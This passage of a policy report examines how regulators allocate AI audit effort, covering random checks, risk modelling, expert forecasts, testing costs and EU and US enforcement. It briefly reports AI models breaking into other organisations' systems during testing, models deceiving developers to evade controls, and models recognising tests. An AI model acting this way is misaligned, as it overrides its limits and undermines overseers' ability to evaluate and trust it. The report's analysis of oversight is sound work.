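Suppose a regulator carries out 1,000 checks a year. Checks chosen by its model find a violation 30 per cent of the time, and random checks would do so 5 per cent of the time. If the regulator makes 100 of the checks random, it will find about 275 violations instead of 300.

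Suppose the model wrongly rates one type of firm as safe. This type makes up a tenth of all firms, and 40 per cent of them break the rules. About ten of the random checks would fall on these firms, and the chance that all ten find no violations is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent. The regulator would almost certainly find a violation among them within a year, whereas without random checks it might never find one.

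Random checks also preserve some deterrence among firms that expect a low risk score, and they let a regulator measure how well it chooses which firms to inspect. The extra random visits in the Gujarat experiment did little to reduce air and water pollution, but researchers needed them to estimate how much the inspectors' own choices helped.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a permanent programme that audits a random sample of tax returns almost line by line. This sample made up about 2 per cent of the returns the IRS audited for 2014.

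### What the authority decides to look for

Those random audits helped researchers explain a racial disparity in audit rates. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, and estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

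Much of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low incomes. The IRS audits these claimants more than most other taxpayers, but that doesn't fully explain the gap, because it audits Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The gap remains among people who underpaid similar amounts of tax.

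Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The main IRS programme for these claimants is designed to find people who claimed too much credit. In the simulations, Black claimants were audited more often than others when that was the goal, but less often when the goal was to find the most underpaid tax of any kind.

The people who underpay the most hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Only part of what they owe shows up as excess credit, so a system based only on excess credit ranks them too low. Black claimants were more likely to break the rules on which children they could claim, and those mistakes show up entirely as excess credit.

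If a tax agency chose which credit claimants to audit by looking for total underpaid tax, the same number of audits would find more money. Each audit would cost more, though, because audits of business income are more complicated than letters asking for proof that a child lives at home. An agency short of money might therefore prefer the cheaper audits, even though they find less and fall more heavily on Black taxpayers.

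The choice of goal explains only part of the gap. Even for a system looking only for excess credits, the gap was larger than the difference in excess claims would justify. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the available data may predict mistakes better for some groups than for others, and that changing the model could narrow the gap without greatly reducing the amount of money it finds.

An AI regulator would face the same kind of choice. If it targeted companies with incomplete documentation, it would probably visit many small firms that can't afford a compliance department. If it targeted systems that attract complaints, it would miss harm to people who don't know that an AI system made a decision about them. The regulator can check for these patterns only if it records whom it audits and whom the systems affect.

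### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditing reform probably transfers best to AI, because it addresses a conflict of interest that doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor can shop for a lenient one, just as a textile plant can. A regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a common fund and have someone else rerun a random fifth of their evaluations. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Random assignment will make little difference if only two or three firms can audit an advanced AI model.

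Repeating a measurement is also harder with AI. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same outlet, typically ten days after the first. A developer can change its model in ten days, so it would have to keep a copy of the version that the auditor tested. Surprise is harder to achieve too. An unannounced visit prevents a plant from turning on its filters just for the audit, but some AI models can recognise a test from its contents, however little notice the developer gets.

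A more basic problem is that there are too few companies. OSHA's records covered about 16,000 cases, and the margin of error was still almost as large as the effect. With 40 companies and equally variable results, the margin would be about 20 times as wide, so audits would have to cut harm roughly in half for the effect to be distinguishable from chance. There are fewer than 40 leading AI developers, so a randomised trial of whole companies is unlikely to show whether audits reduce harm.

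Randomising within a company is more promising. A large developer may have hundreds of research projects and internal AI systems, and auditors could choose among them at random. The results would show which kinds of project have problems, but not how much the prospect of an audit changes the company as a whole.

AI also changes faster than factories do. The OSHA study counted injuries for up to five years after an inspection, and its lists used injury rates that were two years old. Those delays are tolerable for a foundry that uses the same furnace for decades. A model trained on two-year-old AI audits would mostly reflect systems that few people still use, so an AI regulator would need to rely more on recent random checks and less on old records.

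A typical workplace in the OSHA study had between four and five serious injuries a year, so researchers had plenty to count. The worst harms that people fear from AI, by contrast, have never happened, so researchers cannot directly measure whether audits make them less likely, however many audits they study. They could count near misses instead, but an audit might change the number of near misses without changing the risk of a disaster.

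Even for ordinary harms, AI regulators have no agreed measure comparable to an injury rate or a pollution reading. Without one, two studies of the same kind of audit could reach opposite conclusions because one counted reported incidents and the other used evaluation scores.

These obstacles are smaller for the many organisations that use AI in everyday decisions. A regulator of recruitment software, for example, could have independent reviewers judge a random sample of each employer's decisions and count the errors. If there were more high-risk employers than it could audit, it could choose among them at random, as OSHA's software did, and use the rest as a comparison group.

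## Where estimates of risk, effect and cost come from

OSHA could rank workplaces by expected injuries because employers had recorded injuries for years. Most AI regulators and companies have no such records. To choose between controls, they still need to estimate the expected loss, the fraction of it that each control would remove, and the money and staff time each would require. They get many of these estimates by asking experts, building models on the experts' answers, or adjusting incomplete incident counts.

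### Building a risk estimate from parts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from one kind of AI misuse at a time by multiplying four factors. The table applies this method to invented figures for ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
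| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 7% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $20m | $55.4m |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected damage nearly triples.

An attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. If 25 per cent of attackers get in, half of those reach the important files and 40 per cent of those manage to lock them, 5 per cent of all attackers succeed. If AI raised only the first figure, from 25 to 35 per cent, the total would rise to 7 per cent.

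Murray and colleagues take their figures for the scenario without AI from past incidents, published statistics and case studies, and have a specialist review them. To test this review, they gave one specialist twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and the specialist objected to all three.

For the figures with AI, experts look at a task from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They assume that attackers have an AI system that can reliably do this task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. For each factor, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and revise them individually.

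The ranges affect the average as well as the uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the method uses this formula:

- Average = (lowest possible value + 4 × most likely value + highest possible value) ÷ 6

If damage is most likely to be $200,000 but could be anything from $50,000 to $2 million, the average is $475,000. A model that used only the most likely figure would leave out more than half of that average.

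A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together, repeating this many times to get a spread of possible totals. Using one expert per draw keeps some of the links between factors, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. But the method doesn't model the link between the number of attackers and their success rate within one expert's answers. Suppose 50 groups with a 2 per cent success rate and 150 groups with an 8 per cent rate are equally likely. With the other figures in the table unchanged, expected damage averages $26 million, but averaging the two factors separately gives only $20 million.

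The spread reflects experts' uncertainty about the average year, so a company worried about ruin can't use it to estimate how bad the worst years could be. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these tail risks separately.

### Human and simulated experts on cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 security experts invited to take part accepted. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and each made as many as 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For all nine scenarios, the study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to produce estimates in the role of five invented experts.

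Expected damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that fall probably comes from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those used for the figures without AI. Leaving out very high values lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

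In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage were all 70 per cent lower, the total would be about 37 times lower. In the study, the estimated increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

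Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. One human expert apparently overlooked the figure without AI and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The historical data are poor too, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty, so better data on one of them would not fix the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

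The best AI in the study solved about 55 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark and 12.5 per cent in the other. Models have improved a great deal since, so the study's second, much higher set of estimates, for an AI that can do every task in both benchmarks, is probably the better guide now.

When there is little history to draw on, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends placing likelihood and severity in bands that each cover about a factor of ten, instead of looking for precise values. A band can be enough for a decision. If the expected loss is between $1 million and $10 million, a control that removes 20 per cent of it saves between $200,000 and $2 million. The control is therefore worth buying at $100,000, but at $1 million the band is too wide to show whether it is.

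### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares many more risks in much less detail. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

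The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

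With these efforts, average severity fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, depending on the risk. The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. The table shows four of the risks they rated most severe, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe under current practice | Chance with pragmatic efforts | Share of the chance removed |
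|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The last column can't be used to choose a control, even though it looks like a measure of control effectiveness. Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the efforts, so each expert may have imagined a different set of measures. They also didn't ask how well particular measures would work or what they would cost.

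The fall in severity is even harder to use. Moving 11 percentage points of probability from catastrophic to negligible lowers average severity by 0.44, and so does moving 44 percentage points from level 3 (substantial) to level 2 (minor). On the study's scale for financial losses, the first change avoids at least $11 billion of expected loss, while the second avoids at most $44 million.

The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so a regulator using the ranking would have little reason to fund work on the first before the fifth. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the risks are probably correlated, so their probabilities can't simply be combined, and they didn't ask for a joint estimate. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5 per cent chance for each would mean a 71 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

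The panel may have been too pessimistic. Its members study AI risks and had no proven record of forecasting, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### How much a safeguard is expected to remove

In an earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 specific measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent agreed that incident reporting and sharing security information would, and 62 to 87 per cent agreed that outside audits before release would.

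These percentages show how many experts think a measure works, but not how much harm it would prevent. A measure that 90 per cent of experts agree works might remove only 5 per cent of the loss, while one that divides them might remove half. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Those are the conditions most likely to fail when money and staff are short.

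Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to an effect size. They asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts, about the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, gives these median answers from the experts:

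- Baseline: 0.3 per cent
- If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus: 1.25 per cent
- The same, but with two safeguards: 0.4 per cent

One safeguard was to keep the most advanced models closed and protect them against attempts to get around their restrictions. The other was to legally require companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Together, the safeguards remove 68 per cent of the total risk, or 89 per cent of the risk that AI added. A planner who applied the 89 per cent to the total would estimate the remaining risk at about 0.14 per cent, less than half of the baseline. Both percentages come from comparing medians, so they may not match any one expert's view of how well the safeguards work.

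### Two forecasts that went wrong

These experts underestimated how quickly AI would gain some of the abilities in question. Most thought an AI model wouldn't match a team of top virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. A trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks. Some of them could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict how many of the novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

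| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The virologists knew the most about the work but were furthest from the result. The groups were small, though, so chance may have affected the gaps between them.

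Together, the two studies suggest that experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at written tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help novices in a laboratory. This is a problem for any risk model that infers real-world harm from benchmark scores. But the trial used models from summer 2025, so it provides little evidence of how much current models would help.

Seeing the results changed the forecasters' views only modestly. Among the 65 people who answered again, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Before they knew the results, a quarter of forecasters had put the risk at 0.005 per cent or lower, and another quarter had put it at 1 per cent or higher, at least 200 times as high. Parry and colleagues report that the range became much narrower once people had seen the results and one another's forecasts. This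 does not show that the forecasts became more accurate, but the trial gave the forecasters a common fact to start from.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests basing estimates on tests by measuring how long a red team needs to get past the safeguards, then estimating how much misuse that delay would prevent.

### Measuring effectiveness from incident counts

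Real incidents would be better evidence than forecasts if organisations could count them properly. In Dixon's example, a human approval process cut an agent's unauthorised actions from 100 a year to 20, which gave an effectiveness of 80 per cent. This assumes that people reported the same share of incidents in both years and that the agent was equally active. Without those assumptions, the formula becomes:

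- Effectiveness = 1 − (reports after ÷ reports before) × (share reported before ÷ share reported after) × (activity before ÷ activity after)

The table applies it to the same fall from 100 reports to 20.

| What else changed | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Share of incidents reported fell from 50% to 10% | 0% |
| Share of incidents reported rose from 25% to 50% | 90% |
| The agent took half as many actions | 60% |

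A control can change how many incidents people report. Staff may stop reporting incidents if each report leads to an investigation of their team, and the control then looks more effective than it is. A new reporting form can increase the number of reports and make a control look less effective than it is.

Reviewers can estimate the share of incidents that staff report by checking a random sample of the agent's actions. If they find 40 unauthorised actions, of which staff had reported 12, the share is about 30 per cent. Sixty reports would then mean about 200 incidents, or anywhere from about 130 to 330 once sampling error is included. If the reviewers overlook the same incidents as the staff, the true number is higher.

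The organisation also needs to know what would have happened without the control. If reports fell from 100 to 20 in teams with an approval process, but from 100 to 50 in similar teams without one over the same period, the process accounts for only the fall from 50 to 20, an effectiveness of 60 per cent. This comparison is especially useful when a company adds a control after an unusually bad year, because the next year would probably have been better anyway.

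Incidents often share a cause. If one faulty software update produced 80 of the 100 incidents, withdrawing the update would bring the count down to 20 even if the approvers caught nothing. Those 80 incidents then count as roughly one piece of evidence, so the 100 amount to about 21.

Overlap between controls causes a different error, because a control's measured effect depends on which others are already in place. If monitoring and human approval both catch the same half of all failures, whichever a company introduces first will appear to remove 50 per cent of failures and the second will appear to remove none. If approval came second, the company could reasonably drop it, but this result wouldn't show that approval is ineffective at a company without monitoring.

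When there are few incidents, chance alone can make a control look effective. If a company had five serious incidents in the year before it introduced a control and two in the year after, the control appears to have cut incidents by 60 per cent. But even if the control had no effect, the seven incidents would split at least that favourably 23 per cent of the time.

Past losses are also a poor guide to disasters that haven't happened yet. To combine several categories of risk, Dixon suggests weighting each by its share of historical losses. A category with no losses so far would get a weight of zero, however bad a future failure could be.

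### What tests cost

Researchers have published the costs of running tests, which are mostly the fees that AI companies charge for using their models. *Risky-Bench* (2026) tested the safety of seven AI agents with about 1,000 runs each and reports a total cost of about $1,500. But the prices and amounts of text it lists come to about $2,400, which is still a small sum. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks was about $800, and all 242 runs in the data cost about $46,000 in total.

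Long tasks are more expensive because the agent takes many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single run of one software benchmark cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. At that price, 30 runs during development would cost $66,000. *EarlyEval* proposes saving money by predicting, before an agent finishes, whether it will succeed.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of benchmarking AI models was rising even as the models became cheaper to use. It also found that some tests had become too expensive for small academic groups.

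Investigations can cost far more than benchmarks. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of credits to investigate the Hugging Face incident, an attack in which OpenAI's models took part. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, so the company under investigation paid for part of the inquiry.

Government testing bodies also have to pay for permanent staff and equipment. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs at least $84 million a year to do the AI readiness work that the federal AI Action Plan assigns it. The Center's operating budget is $15 million. The $84 million figure comes from an organisation arguing for more funding, whereas researchers took the fees above from usage and price data.

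None of these figures is the full price of an audit, because a usage bill leaves out the time people spend designing the test, arranging access, checking doubtful results and deciding what to do about them. Suppose a test uses $2,000 of AI credits and two weeks of a specialist's time at $4,000 a week. Halving the price of AI would cut the total from $10,000 to $9,000, but each specialist could still run only one such test every two weeks.

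### How far AI can replace the people

AI can take over some of that work, including grading answers, reading records of what an agent did and producing risk estimates, but this doesn't always save money. According to a figure cited in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), evaluating language models commonly costs 10 to 15 per cent of what an organisation spends on running them, because a model that grades every step of a long task has a lot to read. The paper also lists a shortage of human expertise among the obstacles to wider testing.

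In the cyber study, simulated experts can cover nine scenarios quickly, while a full set of human estimates for one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and security. But one human expert still reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values, and only comparison with a human panel showed that the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities. The simulated estimates came from a 2025 model. Newer models may do better, but checking that would again require human experts or real outcomes.

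Another limit is that the checker may not be independent of the system it checks. The Next Web reports that METR's investigation used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Models from the same developer tend to make similar mistakes, so such a checker may miss the problems it is meant to find.

### From ranges to a decision

A decision-maker with only rough ranges for risk, effect and cost can still work out whether a control is worth buying. In this invented example, the three values in each row are equally likely.

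| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the control | $2m | $6m | $20m |
| Share the control removes | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Cost of the control | $250,000 | $350,000 | $500,000 |

The result could be anything from a net loss of $300,000 to a net saving of $5.75 million. If the inputs are independent, the control saves more than it costs in 23 of their 27 combinations. The average net saving is $1.5 million, so a decision-maker who cares about the average should buy the control.

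Learning the exact value of any one input would not change the decision. Even if the expected loss were only $2 million, the control would save $400,000 on average and cost $367,000. Knowing all three inputs exactly would let the decision-maker avoid the four bad combinations, but this is worth only about $22,000 on average, so a $50,000 study to improve the estimates would cost more than it is worth.

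The same uncertainty can matter much more when two controls compete. Suppose the organisation has staff for only one, and the alternative costs the same but would save $1 million, which is 20 per cent of a different loss known to be $5 million. The first control is the better choice because it saves $1.87 million on average. But there is a one in three chance that the loss it reduces is really $2 million, in which case it saves only $400,000, or $600,000 less than the alternative. Finding out the size of that loss before choosing is therefore worth $200,000, a third of $600,000.

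If both controls acted on the same loss and cost the same, the size of the loss would not affect the choice between them. A control that removes 25 per cent of the loss is better than one that removes 20 per cent, whether the loss is $2 million or $20 million.

Murray and colleagues suggest researching the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty about risk. This is a reasonable way to improve a risk model, but it may do little to improve a decision. The size of the loss is the most uncertain input in both examples, yet learning it is worth nothing in the first and $200,000 in the second. A quicker check is to work out how much an input must change to alter the choice (the 27 per cent threshold for the audit in the six-control example, for instance) and whether the estimate could plausibly be that far off.

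The inputs may also be correlated. If the largest loss in the first example always came with the weakest effect, and the smallest loss with the strongest, the average net saving would fall from $1.5 million to $0.9 million, but the control would always pay for itself. If large losses came with strong effects instead, the average would rise to $2.1 million, but the control would lose money a third of the time. So experts should estimate a control's effect separately for small and large losses.

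Price ranges matter less when staff are the constraint. A regulator with money for six audits but only enough teams for three can afford those three whether an audit costs $90,000 or $110,000. An estimate of how many weeks each audit takes would be more useful.

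## How AI regulators and companies allocate effort in practice

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is also short of staff. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

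### Which EU rules apply now

Just before that date, the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules on high-risk systems. Legislators fast-tracked the change so that the new deadlines would be in force before the old one arrived, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates below come from the European Commission and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

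| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Notices for chatbots and labels for deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
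| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The rules in the first four rows apply today. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement of the bans and labelling rules. National authorities cover most systems built by someone other than the maker of the underlying model. No authority has to check recruitment or credit-scoring systems against the high-risk rules for another year, so the AI Office's supervision of model providers is the main test of how the EU allocates its effort.

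### Two people per company

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates advanced models at 36 people. The Commission's own figures are slightly higher. An official said that the AI safety unit had 38 people and the regulation and compliance unit had 34, out of 145 in the whole AI Office (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). An earlier reply to the European Parliament gave "over 40" for the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

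About half of the office therefore does other work. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists units for robotics, health, innovation policy and "AI for Societal Good". Even so, the enforcement side has grown since December 2024, when only about 30 people were working on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200.

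McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, describes the office as expanding by 38 people. But Soares reports that these posts are only proposed and depend on the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis expects about 40 posts to open during 2027, so they won't help with this year's cases.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission later confirmed writing to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. If everyone in the two enforcement units worked only on these requests, there would be just over two people per company, and the extra posts would raise that to between three and four.

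Two people can read a company's answers, but they would struggle to evaluate an advanced model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to help, and a regulation in force since 10 August covers how it appoints them and how companies must give access to their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the AI Office also had only €46.5 million, less than half of what the UK's AI Security Institute started with, and at least two AI Office staff had moved to the British institute.

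### How the AI Office divides its attention

The Commission doesn't appear to have published a risk score, formula or ranking for choosing which companies to investigate. Its actions so far suggest that it sorts companies into tiers and also reacts to events. It sent questions to a broad group of companies, with extra questions for providers of models that may pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

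This order makes sense if reading answers takes much less effort than running evaluations, but its weakness is that the companies write the answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter which points out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and which asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. In March, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, which the EU AI Office could not yet compel them to do (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

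Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Touzet also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible incident has occurred. An office that sets its priorities by the news will assign its staff to cyberattacks, which have already happened, even if another risk has a larger expected loss.

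The law also limits what the office can investigate. According to a New York Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt, which more staff would not resolve.

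Large fines can partly make up for a small staff. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. If a company that size could save €200 million by skipping a duty, a 2.3 per cent chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it. But the Commission has to be willing to impose such a fine. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports.

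### New York City waits for complaints

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) describe the outcome as compliance with a procedure that leaves other mechanisms to fix problems.

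For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Some of the other 373 employers may not use automated hiring tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the law's narrow definition. An outsider can't tell these employers from violators, which makes the missing audits hard to act on.

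The city's consumer and worker protection department relies mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025 and found that it had received two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline about these tools never reached the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

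The last two numbers are the most informative because they come from two reviews of the same companies, so differences between employers can't explain the gap. The 17 cases are only potential violations, and the auditors may have read the law more strictly than a court would. But if even a third of them are real, the department missed most of the violations.

Complaints are also likely to miss the worst offenders, because an employer that hides its software entirely gives people nothing to complain about, unlike one that publishes an unflattering audit.

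The fines could deter employers if the city found more violations. A first violation costs up to $500, later ones cost up to $1,500, and each day of use counts separately, so a full year of illegal use could cost about $546,500. An employer that cares only about money would buy a $20,000 bias audit (an invented price) if it thought its chance of paying the full fine was above about 4 per cent. There were two complaints in two years, so many employers could reasonably assume their chance was lower.

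### Incident reports and who reads them

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

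| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code: a death | 10 days |
| EU code: other serious harm | 15 days |
| California: imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California: other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The deadlines reflect a rough ranking by urgency, but neither law includes a method for deciding which reports to investigate first. A separate EU reporting duty covers high-risk systems, but it will probably have little effect until the rules for those systems apply in December 2027.

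Neither regime has published how many reports it receives. California's first annual summary is due in 2027. In the EU, the Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk's November newsletter, so the existing reports probably did not give a full count.

Definitions may explain part of the gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A model that breaks into another company's servers during a test, and hurts nobody, could therefore meet neither definition, even though a regulator would learn a lot from such a near miss.

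Nobody outside these offices can tell whether they have enough staff to follow up without knowing how many reports they receive and how long each one takes. Other authorities are adding staff. New York's attorney general set up an AI enforcement unit in November, according to Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit as states crack down* (2026). The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and the same two units in Brussels will have to deal with much of the information these bring in.

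### North Carolina does the cheaper things first

Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after the state published its AI roadmap in July 2026. They also analysed 49 governance documents from 19 states. They hadn't planned to study limited capacity, but added it to their framework because the first officials they interviewed described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had.

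The state has made the most progress on duties to identify which AI systems it runs and who is responsible for them, and these duties are already in effect. Agencies are also supposed to notify people whom AI may affect, but the framework that calls for this creates no enforceable right. Procedures for challenging and correcting an AI-assisted decision are still advisory.

A staff shortage would produce this pattern, since listing systems takes far less work than staffing an appeals process. Ordinary planning would also produce it, because an agency can't offer appeals against systems it doesn't know it has. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and the nine interviewees, all from one state's council, may not represent the officials who do the daily work. The roadmap gives each missing protection an owner and a date, so researchers will be able to check whether the later steps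 happen.

Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that used public records to check whether agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements. The review could confirm this for fewer than 40 per cent of them.

### Developers' thresholds

Leading developers decide how much testing and protection a model needs mainly by what it can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework uses two groups of tests to assign a model to a capability tier. Automated tests, which can be repeated often, screen for signs that a model may have crossed a threshold. "Deep dives", which can involve outside experts and red teams, then check what the automated tests found.

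Anthropic's policy at the time began with a similar check. A model needed a full assessment if it was notably more capable than the last one tested, for example because it had used four times as much effective computing power, or if six months of improvements had built up. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft and against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it had. Both companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

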